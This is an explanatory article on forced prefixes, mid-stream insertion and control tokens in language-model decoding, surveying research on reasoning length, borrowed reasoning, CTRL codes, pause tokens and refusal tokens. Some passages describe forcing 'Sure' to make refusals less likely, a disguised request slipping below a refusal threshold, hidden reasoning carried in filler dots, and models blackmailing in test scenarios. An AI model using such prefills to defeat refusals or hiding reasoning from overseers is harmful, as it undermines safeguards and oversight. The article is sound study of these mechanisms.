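# Forced prefixes and inserted control tokens in language-model decoding

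## What does it mean to force a prefix or insert a control token?

A forced prefix, also called a prefill, is text that someone places at the start of a language model's answer so that the model has to continue from it. In mid-stream insertion, someone stops the model partway through an answer and adds words there. They can also add or block a control token, which is a token that marks structure or switches behaviour, such as the one that ends a stretch of reasoning. None of these steps changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

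### One token at a time

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, a word or part of one. At each step the model takes in all the tokens so far, computes a score for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the step repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support model that has read "refund order please" and has four possible next tokens. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64% for looking up the order, 20% for escalating the case, 14% for asking a question and 2% for denying the request. A greedy decoder always picks the most likely token. A sampling decoder picks at random according to the probabilities, so it would ask a question about one time in seven. A setting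 called temperature makes the probabilities more uneven or more equal. The probability of looking up the order rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2.

The decoder draws token *t* of the answer from P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and the earlier y's are the answer so far. The expression has no term for who chose those earlier tokens. Training on existing text also uses earlier tokens that the model didn't choose. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this procedure as teacher forcing: the trainer feeds the model the correct token, regardless of which one it would have picked, and has it predict the next. A model therefore does most of its early learning by continuing text that somebody else wrote.

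A conversation goes through the same loop. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for open models, explains how software flattens the messages of a chat into a single token sequence. Control tokens mark which parts belong to the system (standing directions from whoever runs the model), the user and the assistant. This fixed layout is called the chat template, and it varies even between two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records the markers of every model it tests, because its experiment places the same passage, byte for byte, under different roles and changes nothing else.

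Many templates end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. An ordinary chat reply therefore often starts from a forced control token. Reasoning models also use a thinking block, a delimited stretch in which the model writes its reasoning before its answer, and the template may add the marker that opens this block too. The template of the reasoning model QwQ-32B ended with that marker, as tomasmcm pointed out in *Allow prefilling assistant message*, so the model's output began inside the thinking block.

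Three kinds of later training shape what a chat model does with all this. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on example requests paired with the answers they want. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into a reasoning model this way, using 1,000 questions with worked solutions and 26 minutes of training on 16 graphics processors.

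In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on answers it generates itself. A person or a program scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

Refusal training applies either method to harmful requests, with a polite refusal as the answer to copy or reward. The model learns a tendency, stored in its weights like any other, to begin its reply to such a request with something like "I can't help with that".

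### The three operations

A user might ask a model "How many r in raspberry?", an example from Muennighoff and colleagues. To force a prefix, the operator lets the software build the sequence up to the start of the assistant's turn, adds "Spelled out, raspberry is r, a, s," and leaves the turn open. The model might then write "p, b, e, r, r, y, so there are three." The user sees one sentence, with no sign of where the prefix ends.

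Forcing a prefix requires leaving the turn open. A template normally closes each message with an end marker, and the model treats a message with that marker as finished. Hugging Face's library has a setting that removes the marker. An example in its guide asks for an answer in JSON, a data format, and supplies `{"name": "` so that the model has to complete the string. With reasoning models, the position of the prefix also matters. A prefix in the answer field closes the thinking block before the model has begun, so the model cannot reason there, while a prefix in the reasoning field leaves the block open.

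After a forced prefix p of *k* tokens, the model generates the next token from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, p₁, …, pₖ). Under plain sampling, this gives the same distribution of replies as sampling repeatedly without the prefix and keeping only the replies that begin with p. The operator gains little by forcing a likely opening, such as "There are", and a great deal by forcing one that would appear once in a million replies, but in the second case the model has to continue a kind of text it almost never produces.

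Mid-stream insertion forces a prefix after the model has started writing, so the prefix begins with the model's own words. Suppose the model has written "The word raspberry has". The operator stops it, appends "the letters r, a, s, p, b, e, r, r, y, and that makes" and restarts it, and the model finishes with "three r's." In *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a developer on OpenAI's forum described how an API customer might do this by watching the output until "Chat" appears, stopping the call, and sending a second request that ends with the same text plus "GPT".

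Programs can also make these insertions. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes two such methods for comparison. Dynasor-CoT inserts a probing question into the reasoning at regular intervals and ends the reasoning once successive interim answers agree. ThinkLess inserts only a control token, the marker that closes the thinking block, immediately after the marker that opens it, so the block is empty and the model goes straight to its answer.

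The third operation changes the scores before the decoder picks a token. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) set the score of a banned token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero and divides all the probability among the other tokens. In the customer-support example, blocking the lookup would leave escalation at about 56%, a question at 39% and a denial at 5%.

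Banning a word is harder than banning a token because a word can span several tokens and its spelling variants must be blocked too. If "Alternatively" takes three tokens, Yu and colleagues let the model write the first two and block the third, so that other words with the same beginning remain possible. To cover spelling variants, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) collected every vocabulary token containing one of its banned words, then manually removed false matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

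Replacement combines suppression with insertion. In the raspberry example, the model of Muennighoff and colleagues went through the word letter by letter but skipped an r, going straight from the seventh letter to "y". It counted two r's and was about to close its thinking block when the software blocked the closing marker and inserted "Wait" instead. The model then went back to the question, spelled the word in full and counted three. "Wait" was a natural choice because reasoning models already use it when they reconsider; *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found it to be the most common marker of reflection across the DeepSeek-R1 series. The software can also append the closing marker once the reasoning reaches a token limit. Muennighoff and colleagues call the two techniques together budget forcing. The raspberry transcript is a hand-picked success, so it illustrates the mechanism but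 doesn't show how often it helps.

### The same request by other means

An operator or developer who wants the model to spell the word before it counts could try at least five methods.

| Method | On the raspberry request | What changes | Could the model still skip the spelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced prefix | The operator writes "Spelled out, raspberry is r," into the answer | Text in the model's own turn | It could break off, but the opening stands |
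| System prompt | The operator writes "Spell a word out before you count its letters" ahead of the user's message | Text outside the model's turn | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains on many counting questions with spelled-out answers | The weights, for all later requests | Yes, though seldom if the training took |
| Activation steering | The operator adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representation while it writes | The computation between text and scores | Yes |
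| Constrained decoding | The decoder permits only single letters and commas until nine letters stand | The tokens on offer at each step | No, but it could spell the word wrongly |

A system prompt tells the model how to behave, while a forced prefix supplies the start of the output directly. Yu and colleagues tried both instruction and direct intervention to reduce words such as "wait" and "hmm" in a model's reasoning. Their "soft" version told the model in the prompt to avoid the words and write formally, and their "hard" version blocked the words' tokens. A model may ignore an instruction, while a block covers only the words on its list, so the model can still say the same thing in other words.

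Asking a model to avoid something can even make it do it more. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) told OPT-6.7B, a model without instruction training, not to write toxic text, and its average toxicity on the most toxic prompts rose from 0.375 to 0.441. Chat models follow instructions far better, so this result is a poor guide to their behavior. But it shows that a prompt's effect depends on the model's training, whereas a forced prefix appears in the answer regardless of training.

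As Pei and colleagues put it, fine-tuning alters the model's distribution at training time, not at inference, when the model is used. An operator can change or drop a forced prefix from one request to the next without any training. Fine-tuning needs data and computing time, and it then affects requests that nobody had in mind.

Activation steering edits the long lists of numbers that a model computes from its context. The model computes the next-token scores from the last of these lists, and steering changes one or more lists before that step. The edit adds no text, so a reader of the transcript cannot see it, and the model does not process it as part of its answer. A forced prefix, by contrast, remains in the context, and every later token depends on it.

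Forced prefixes are hardest to distinguish from constrained decoding. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (2017) treats a required opening as a special case, with a single constraint placed at the start of the output. A forced prefix permits exactly one token at each of the first *k* steps and any token afterwards. The usual kind of constrained decoding, such as guaranteeing valid JSON, applies its rule until the output ends and leaves the model a choice at most steps. Suppression is a small constraint of that kind, so it belongs to both families. In practice, the useful distinction is whether the operator supplies text or only narrows the model's options.

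### Who can do it

Whoever runs the serving software (the program that loads the model and answers requests) can perform all three operations on any request without the user knowing.

A customer who uses a model through a provider's programming interface (API) can do only what the provider permits. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, older documentation for a feature the company has since restricted, showed customers how to start Claude's answer to a question about its favourite colour with text ending in "it would be green because" and let the model supply the reason. It also recommended using an opening brace as a prefix to get JSON without an introduction. Support varies by provider, and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, documentation for a library that connects programs to many providers, explains how to check whether a model accepts a prefix. If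 it does, a customer can also insert text partway through a response by stopping generation, adding the text to the output so far, and sending the result back as a prefix. Methods that change the model's token scores at each step are harder to use through an API, as Pei and colleagues noted of GPT-3's.

Anyone who downloads open weights becomes the operator and can replace a restrictive template. For example, QwQ-32B's template closed every message, including the assistant's last one, which ruled out a prefix. To allow one, tomasmcm posted a rewritten template that left the last message open.

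### Origins in translation and in arithmetic

Forced prefixes predate chat models. Knowles and Koehn (2016), in *Neural Interactive Translation Prediction*, trace the idea to TransType, a project with publications from 2000, in which a translator typed the beginning of a sentence and the machine proposed the rest. Translation systems of that period built sentences from stored phrases, which made a typed prefix hard to handle because the system had to determine which source words it already covered. Wuebker, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Models and Inference for Prefix-Constrained Machine Translation*, designed a search method for typed prefixes and raised the share of correct next words from 28.5% to 41.2% on English–German news. A neural system reached 53.0% but ran about a hundred times slower.

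Neural systems made the method almost trivial because they already wrote one word at a time. Wuebker and colleagues fed the decoder the translator's words instead of its own choices, then let it search freely after the prefix ended. Knowles and Koehn did the same for German–English and predicted 61.6% of words correctly, against 43.3% for the older kind of system. They also found early evidence that text the system didn't write can make its predictions worse. After a wrong guess, their system got the next word right 55.9% of the time on average, but only 44.1% of the time when it had given the translator's word a probability below 1%.

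Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) extended the technique from translation to reasoning in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They wrote a question, then "A:" for the answer, then "Let's think step by step", and let the model continue. Their main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, completed plain text, so "A:" marked the start of the answer, as a control token does in a chat template. After the model wrote its reasoning, they appended a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which would now be called a mid-stream insertion.

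Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The phrase did not clearly improve accuracy on two sets of commonsense questions. The baseline also used a forced opening, a phrase such as "The answer is" that prompted the model to give the result immediately. The experiment therefore compared two forced openings, which differed in accuracy by 61 percentage points on MultiArith.

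## Why do a few inserted tokens change so much of what follows?

A forced prefix rules out every reply that begins differently, so each kind of reply becomes more or less likely depending on how often it begins with that prefix. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule and the opening brace

Suppose an operator asks a model for a customer's details. Left alone, the model would answer in JSON 5% of the time and in prose the other 95%. An opening brace starts 90% of the JSON answers and 0.1% of the prose answers. With c for the kind of answer, x for the request and p for the prefix, the rule is

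P(c | x, p) = P(p | x, c) × P(c | x) / P(p | x).

The denominator, the share of all answers that begin with a brace, is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95, or about 4.6%. JSON answers make up 4.5 of those 4.6 percentage points, so forcing the brace raises the probability of JSON from 5% to about 98%.

The calculation is easier with odds, which start at 1 to 19 for JSON against prose. A brace is 900 times as common at the start of JSON as at the start of prose, so forcing one changes the odds to 900 to 19, or about 47 to 1. If "Here" opened 30% of both kinds of answer, the ratio would be 1 and forcing the word would not affect the format. In a longer prefix, each token has its own ratio, given the tokens before it, and the ratios multiply. Most words are about as likely in one kind of answer as in the other, so a few tokens that are much more likely in one kind can account for nearly all of the change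 in the odds.

The effect also depends on how often the model would have used JSON anyway. If it answered this request in JSON only 0.05% of the time, forcing the same brace would raise that to about 31%. The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Most open with one of a few stock phrases, so forcing "Sure" makes them much less likely, a weakness related to what researchers call shallow safety alignment.

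### Opening words that select a style of reasoning

Some real reasoning models come close to having a list of answer types. DeepSeek made small "distilled" models by training them on text from its larger ones. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) point out that this text mixed two styles. Solutions from DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model, go straight to the answer, while those from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 include backtracking and checking. A distilled model can write in either style, and its first word largely determines which one it uses.

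Lin, Fu and colleagues had found the pattern the year before, in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025). They gave a distilled model with 7 billion parameters (weights) the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 test and sorted its responses by length. The 100 shortest averaged 262.5 tokens and typically began with "To" or "First", while the 100 longest averaged 24,389 and typically began with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing "To" at the start of the reasoning cut its length by a factor of 5.4 in this model and 3.3 in one with 32 billion parameters, but the models kept only 60% and 68% of their accuracy on demanding tasks, respectively.

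A model's default style can be a poor fit for the question. Nguyen and colleagues asked distilled models for sums in unfamiliar number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7. The models mostly went straight to an answer, and forcing an opening such as "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, the models tended to deliberate at length, and they did better when forced to open with "To", which kept them brief.

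Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on maths solutions. Late in training, accuracy on the first try kept rising, but the models solved fewer problems when given many tries at each. Starting each attempt with a token drawn from the eight most likely first tokens recovered much of the loss and worked better than raising the temperature. Training had made other approaches rare without removing them, so a different opening could bring them back, as the filter picture predicts.

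Words partway through an answer can also mark a change of style. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that in two distilled models, more than 90% of the reasoning steps that began with "Wait" reflected on or corrected earlier work. But the models wrote those "Wait"s themselves, presumably at points where a check was already likely, so the word may have less effect when software inserts it elsewhere.

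An inserted token's position matters because most tokens have little effect on the final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 by going through an answer one token at a time and sampling new endings from each alternative. In one example, the choice between "2021" and "2024" determined whether the final answer was Queen Elizabeth or King Charles, but some of the words that changed the outcome looked unimportant. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), found that the probabilities of the final answers stay steady over long stretches and then shift sharply, sometimes after a single token. With few samples, it is hard to tell a real shift from noise.

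### Changing one token and keeping the next 199

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, tested whether an opening word works only by setting the tone of the next few sentences. They changed the word and kept those sentences, which should have no effect if tone is all that matters. They used three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, two built on Qwen (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one built on Llama (8 billion), with 500 questions from GSM8K and all 500 from MATH-500.

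Each model wrote its reasoning from a forced first token. "Okay" and "Alright" tend to start long reasoning, while "To" and "First" tend to start short reasoning. The researchers then took the first 200 tokens, swapped the first one for a token of the opposite type, kept the other 199 and sampled three continuations. As a baseline, they averaged the original remainder with two new continuations of the unedited text.

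| Model and test | Tokens remaining, long opening changed to "To" | Accuracy | Tokens remaining, short opening changed to "Okay" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% | 48 → 510 | 74.1% → 75.4% |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 1,019 → 483 | 94.8% → 93.7% | 43 → 75 | 82.8% → 83.0% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 1,348 → 683 | 89.0% → 86.6% | 47 → 235 | 54.5% → 56.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 3,343 → 1,968 | 78.5% → 76.4% | 266 → 2,260 | 62.8% → 70.9% |
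| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 2,796 → 2,278 | 88.6% → 88.2% | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 3,101 → 2,368 | 81.4% → 80.8% | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

The first token changed the remaining length in every case. In the smallest model on GSM8K, switching to "To" removed more than two-thirds of the remaining reasoning and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The reverse switch made the same model write ten times as much and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Longer reasoning helped far more on the harder MATH-500 problems, where accuracy rose by 8 to 13 points. The two halves of the table have different baselines because the reverse test could use only short-style solutions that had reached 200 tokens. For Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, that left 165 of the 500 questions.

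One GSM8K problem is to find how many goldfish a pet shop sold. The 7B model's original reasoning began "Okay, so I need to figure out how many goldfish" and continued for another 659 tokens after the first 200. The model used much of that remainder to recheck its answer of 110. When "First" replaced "Okay" and the next 199 tokens stayed the same, the model reached 110 after another 224 tokens.

Later text weakened the effect of switching the first word to "To", but slowly. For the smallest model on GSM8K, the remaining output was 17% of its usual length when the researchers kept the next 49 tokens, and 29% when they kept 199. Under the simple version of Bayes' rule, where each token is independent evidence about style, 199 tokens of chatty reasoning should outweigh one odd word at the start. The shortening also doesn't look like a breakdown caused by a garbled opening, since the switch never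 lowered accuracy by more than 2.4 points at the 200-token mark.

### How the first token keeps its influence

To find where the first token still mattered, Liu and colleagues computed the next-token probabilities at each position twice, once with a short-style first token and once with a long-style one, with identical text in between. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

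Jₜ = ½ KL(Sₜ ‖ Mₜ) + ½ KL(Lₜ ‖ Mₜ).

Sₜ and Lₜ are the two sets of probabilities at position *t*, Mₜ is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Jₜ is zero when the first token makes no difference to the next choice, and it was low at most positions. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for about 69–82% of the total. The peaks clustered early in the reasoning, but some came much later.

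A model uses attention to weight each earlier token when it computes the next one, and these weights also affect how closely it follows an inserted instruction. The sensitive positions tended to put more weight on the first token than other positions did. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers tested it by setting the weight on the first token to zero wherever Jₜ passed a threshold, changing nothing else. This shrank the difference in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" by 51–96% across the three models and two tests. Doing the same at every third position shrank the difference less, even though the targeted version affected only 0.6% to 23% of positions.

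For a question about a sister's age, the 7B model wrote 125 tokens of reasoning after "First" and 1,030 after "Okay". With the blocks in place, it wrote 178 after "First" and 168 after "Okay". All four versions gave the right answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers didn't change attention and kept "First" as the opening. At the sensitive positions, they drew the next token from the probabilities the model would have had if the opening had been "Okay". This made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long as usual, and the opposite replacement shortened it by 53–90%. So a small set of later choices can make reasoning long or short. The experiments changed these positions as a group, so they don't show which individual choices matter most.

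All three models are small and learned from the same teacher, and their training mixed two styles, which is why the first word reveals so much about what follows. Larger models, or models trained another way, may behave differently. The researchers also stopped each trace at 8,192 tokens, which understates the length of the longest ones, and they scored unfinished answers as wrong. The results were less clear outside maths. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changing a long-style opening to a short-style one cut the remaining length by only 5–13%, and for two of the three models, blocking every third position narrowed the gap more than blocking the sensitive positions.

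### Prefixes the model would almost never write

Bayes' rule applies to whatever probabilities a model has, but training shapes some of them much more than others. Suppose a prefix would open one JSON answer in a billion and one prose answer in ten billion. Seeing that prefix multiplies the odds of JSON over prose by 10. But text like that hardly appeared in training, so training did little to make either probability accurate. The model continues by extrapolating from other cases, which may well give a sensible result but isn't guaranteed to.

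A prefix can look ordinary and still be rare in training. The same characters can be split into tokens in several ways, and a prefix that stops partway through a token may force a split that almost never appeared in training. In an example from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), the most likely next token after "Hello, worl" produces "Hello, worlwide". In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when a prompt ended partway through a token, leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they gave it when the prompt ended at a token boundary. Larger models did no better, and often did worse. Ending the prompt on a whole word doesn't always avoid the problem, because in Chinese up to 25% of word boundaries don't match token boundaries.

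With longer insertions, a model may also have to recover from reasoning that doesn't belong to the problem. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open models on problems that each could already solve. They cut off a model's correct reasoning, inserted the first fifth of its reasoning about a different question, and let it continue. On maths problems that all 15 models had solved in all eight tries, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. Their recovery rates ranged from 29.3% to 98.4%, and ordinary test scores didn't predict them. AM-Thinking-32B had the best maths scores of the group but recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

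The insertion did the most harm when it came before the model had written anything. Models usually begin by restating the question, and when Li and Goyal kept that first paragraph in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. The restatement adds no information, so it probably helps by giving later reasoning something relevant to draw on.

Foreign text can also have too little effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes edits to models' reasoning in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in another context barely changed what the models did, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacement sentences sampled from the model at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or the whistleblowing. Length may explain part of the contrast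 with Li and Goyal, who inserted a fifth of a reasoning trace instead of a sentence. Some recent models can also detect when someone else has written part of their turn, which may be another reason they disregard it.

### Partial reasoning from another model

In *Reasoning that Travels* (May 2026), Cheng, Chen and colleagues tested how much of one model's reasoning another model needs. Three stronger models (Qwen3-4B, its "Thinking" version and GPT-OSS-20B) wrote reasoning for a set of problems. The researchers cut each piece of reasoning into ten segments and gave four weaker models the first segment, then the first two, and so on. In one condition, they closed the thinking block after the borrowed text, so the weaker model had to answer at once. In the other, they left the block open so the model could keep reasoning. At each length, they took a majority vote over five samples.

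Given the complete borrowed reasoning, the weaker models came within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger ones, on average, on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On their own, they scored 16–46%, compared with 70–84% for the stronger models. But much of the improvement came from copying. When the weaker models had to answer immediately after seeing only part of the reasoning, their accuracy stayed low until late in the text, and all four improved at nearly the same points. They gave 94.5% of their first correct answers at or after the segment in which the borrowed text stated the answer.

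When the weaker model could continue reasoning, 88.11% of first correct answers came before the segment containing the answer. Some of these may be problems the weaker model could have solved unaided, so a narrower analysis is more informative. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 cases in which the model failed without help but succeeded before the answer appeared. In 235 of them, the borrowed text mainly offered an approach, such as a way of setting up the equations, and in 234 it contained intermediate results. The remaining 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

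The other two tests gave different patterns. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the weaker models already differed before they received any borrowed reasoning. When models had to answer at once, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the text stated the answer. The models were probably relying on what they knew. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles whose solutions fill a grid, models that had to answer at once had seen an average of 82.8% of the correct entries when they first got a puzzle right, compared with 37.7% for models that could continue.

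Agreement among the weaker models was a useful sign that they had received enough of the stronger model's reasoning. On AIME, stopping the first time all four gave the same immediate answer used 68% of that reasoning, but accuracy was 12 points lower than the stronger model's. Waiting until they agreed at two successive lengths used 82%, with no loss of accuracy.

Li and Goyal got much weaker results from borrowed reasoning, but they used harder problems, which a model had solved at most once in eight tries. They gave the model the first 20–80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On maths problems that were hard for all ten models in this part of the study, no model solved more than 9.2%. On problems chosen separately for each model, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the borrowed passages already contained the answer. The models sometimes rejected a correct answer and continued with incorrect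 reasoning. Borrowed reasoning therefore seems to help most with problems that a model can almost solve on its own, although this comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and problems.

Very short insertions can help too. In *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026), the baseline model solved 18.08% of a set of hard problems at least once in eight attempts. Inserting eight tokens from another model at position 50 raised this to 23.16%. Inserting 16 tokens raised it to 26.55%, but 32 raised it only to 24.29%. Eight tokens can hold very little of a solution, so the gain more likely comes from starting the model on an approach it seldom takes by itself.

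## What do specially trained control tokens add?

An ordinary opening word such as "Okay" changes what follows because of the text that happened to follow it in training. A developer can also create such an association on purpose by sorting the training examples into types, putting a fixed token in front of every example of one type, and training the model as usual to predict the next token. When the model is in use, an operator can force the token to get that type of text, block it to avoid that type, or change its probability.

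The control token may be an existing word or a new entry in the vocabulary. A new entry needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), each new embedding started as the average of the existing ones plus a little random noise, so the token had no meaning of its own before training. The developer sets the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule by choosing which training texts the token precedes. A token that comes before every refusal and nothing else is about the strongest evidence of a refusal that the model can learn.

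### Codes for source and quality

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, used the source of each text as its label. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, cut into stretches of 256 or 512 tokens, and put a code such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror" at the start of each stretch. The objective was next-token prediction with the code c added to the context:

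p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c).

Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the Horror code, and a satisfied customer's review under the Reviews code. Adding a rating after the Reviews code made the review kind or harsh. Some of the training text used its web address as the code, and the model learned how these addresses were structured. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018.

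Bayes' rule also lets the model guess the source c of a text x, since p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) × p(c). With every source equally likely beforehand, the model's top guess for "Global warming is a lie." was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Removing the full stop changed the top guess to a forum for simple explanations. The evidence that the codes control the output consists of sample texts, with no success rates.

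In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled text by quality instead of source. In one experiment, a classifier scored the toxicity of each sentence in 1.95 million documents. Sentences below a toxicity threshold got a "good" token in front, and the rest got a "bad" token. To generate text, they forced the "good" token at the start and blocked both tokens after that. The output's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally on the same text.

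A model can still learn about language from bad text that is labelled rather than deleted. Korbak and colleagues found that deleting the text worked well on behaviour, but in two of their three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tested. Labelling from the start of training also helped. The model with labels throughout training scored 0.0013 for leaking personal information (lower is better), while models that got labels only in the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023.

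The labels made models harder to attack, but not safe. When another model searched for prompts that would elicit bad text, scores for such text were still rising after ten rounds. All the models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Google's larger PaLM 2 later used control tokens in a fraction of its pretraining data, with good results for toxicity according to Korbak and colleagues.

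### Tokens that add computation without words

A model computes one vector per layer for each token in its context. If K tokens come before the answer, each layer computes K vectors, and adding M dummy tokens raises that to K + M. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could use the extra vectors. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, a tenth of which were copies of a "pause" token inserted at random positions. They didn't train the model to predict pauses, since the pauses were there only to delay its output. For each test task, they then fine-tuned it with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer.

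The model beat its ordinary counterpart on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, a reading test, and 8 on CommonSenseQA, but only one on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the researchers added pauses only during fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and the GSM8K score fell. Ten pauses worked best on GSM8K, and 50 gave no benefit.

Written reasoning also allows more operations in sequence than pauses do. A reasoning model feeds each word it writes back in at the bottom layer, so M words across L layers allow roughly M × L sequential operations. Pauses add parallel computation within each layer, but they don't feed the model's output back in. This may be why arithmetic, which needs steps in order, gained so little from pauses.

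Goyal and colleagues also put 10 or 50 full stops before the answers of a model with no pause training, and found no gain. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) suggests that learning to use filler is hard. After training on a mixture of filler sequences and sequences with reasoning fitted to each problem, accuracy on the filler sequences stayed at baseline for problems of length 12 and 14. One run at length 10 passed 95%, but it still reached 93.0% with a tenth of the filler, so the model was hardly using the filler.

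More recent results from larger models differ. *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026) reports that frontier-scale models carry out multi-step reasoning over dots or counting sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", and that the vectors at those positions contain the intermediate results. Someone reading the output would see only the dots or numbers, but an auditor with access to the model's internal vectors could recover much more. The paper describes a method that extracts intermediate values without labelled examples.

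### A refusal token with an adjustable threshold

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put a "refuse" token before every refusal in their fine-tuning data and a "respond" token before every other answer. The model therefore starts each reply by predicting one of the two, and its probability for "refuse" serves as a score for the request. The software emits "refuse" when

p(refuse | x) > T,

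where the operator sets T. Without such a token, the same information is spread over "I'm sorry", "I can't", "Unfortunately" and many other openings.

Suppose a model assigns refusal probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.08 to five harmful requests, and 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01 to five harmless ones. The harmful request at 0.08 might be disguised as a scene for a novel, and the harmless one at 0.55 might ask how to kill a Python process. If the model always follows the token, the probability threshold for refusing determines both the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests it fulfils) and the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests it refuses).

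| Threshold T | Harmful-compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 60% |

Lowering T from 0.5 to 0.3 stops one more harmful request without refusing any more harmless ones. Lowering it further to 0.1 refuses two more harmless requests and stops no more harmful ones. No threshold brings both rates to zero, because the disguised request scores below three of the harmless ones, and only different training could change that order.

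An operator has to test several values of the threshold T on labelled requests, because calculating the best one requires scores that are accurate probabilities of harm. If the scores were accurate and fulfilling a harmful request were nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best threshold would be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The invented scores in the example aren't accurate, so that threshold gives a total penalty of 9 + 3 = 12 units, while 0.05 gives only 3. Real scores can also be inaccurate. Jain and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.27 between the refusal rates their model predicted and the rates that occurred.

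The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 harmless requests that resembled ones to refuse. The test had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer. When the added data contained only refusals, the model wrongly refused 31.8% of the requests it should have answered. Adding the harmless look-alikes lowered this rate to 18.2%, and adding the two tokens lowered it further to 13.3%, so the look-alikes reduced wrong refusals more than the tokens did. With T at 0.1, the model refused more requests in every category it was supposed to refuse, but the wrong refusal rate rose to 22.8%.

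Using a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two of the tokens raised the rate of correct refusals from 85.6% to 93.6% for unanswerable questions and from 85.2% to 90.1% for requests that treat the model as human. Over-refusal rose only slightly, from 11.6% to 11.9%. However, the researchers chose those thresholds on the same requests they used for the test, so the results are probably better than they would be on new requests.

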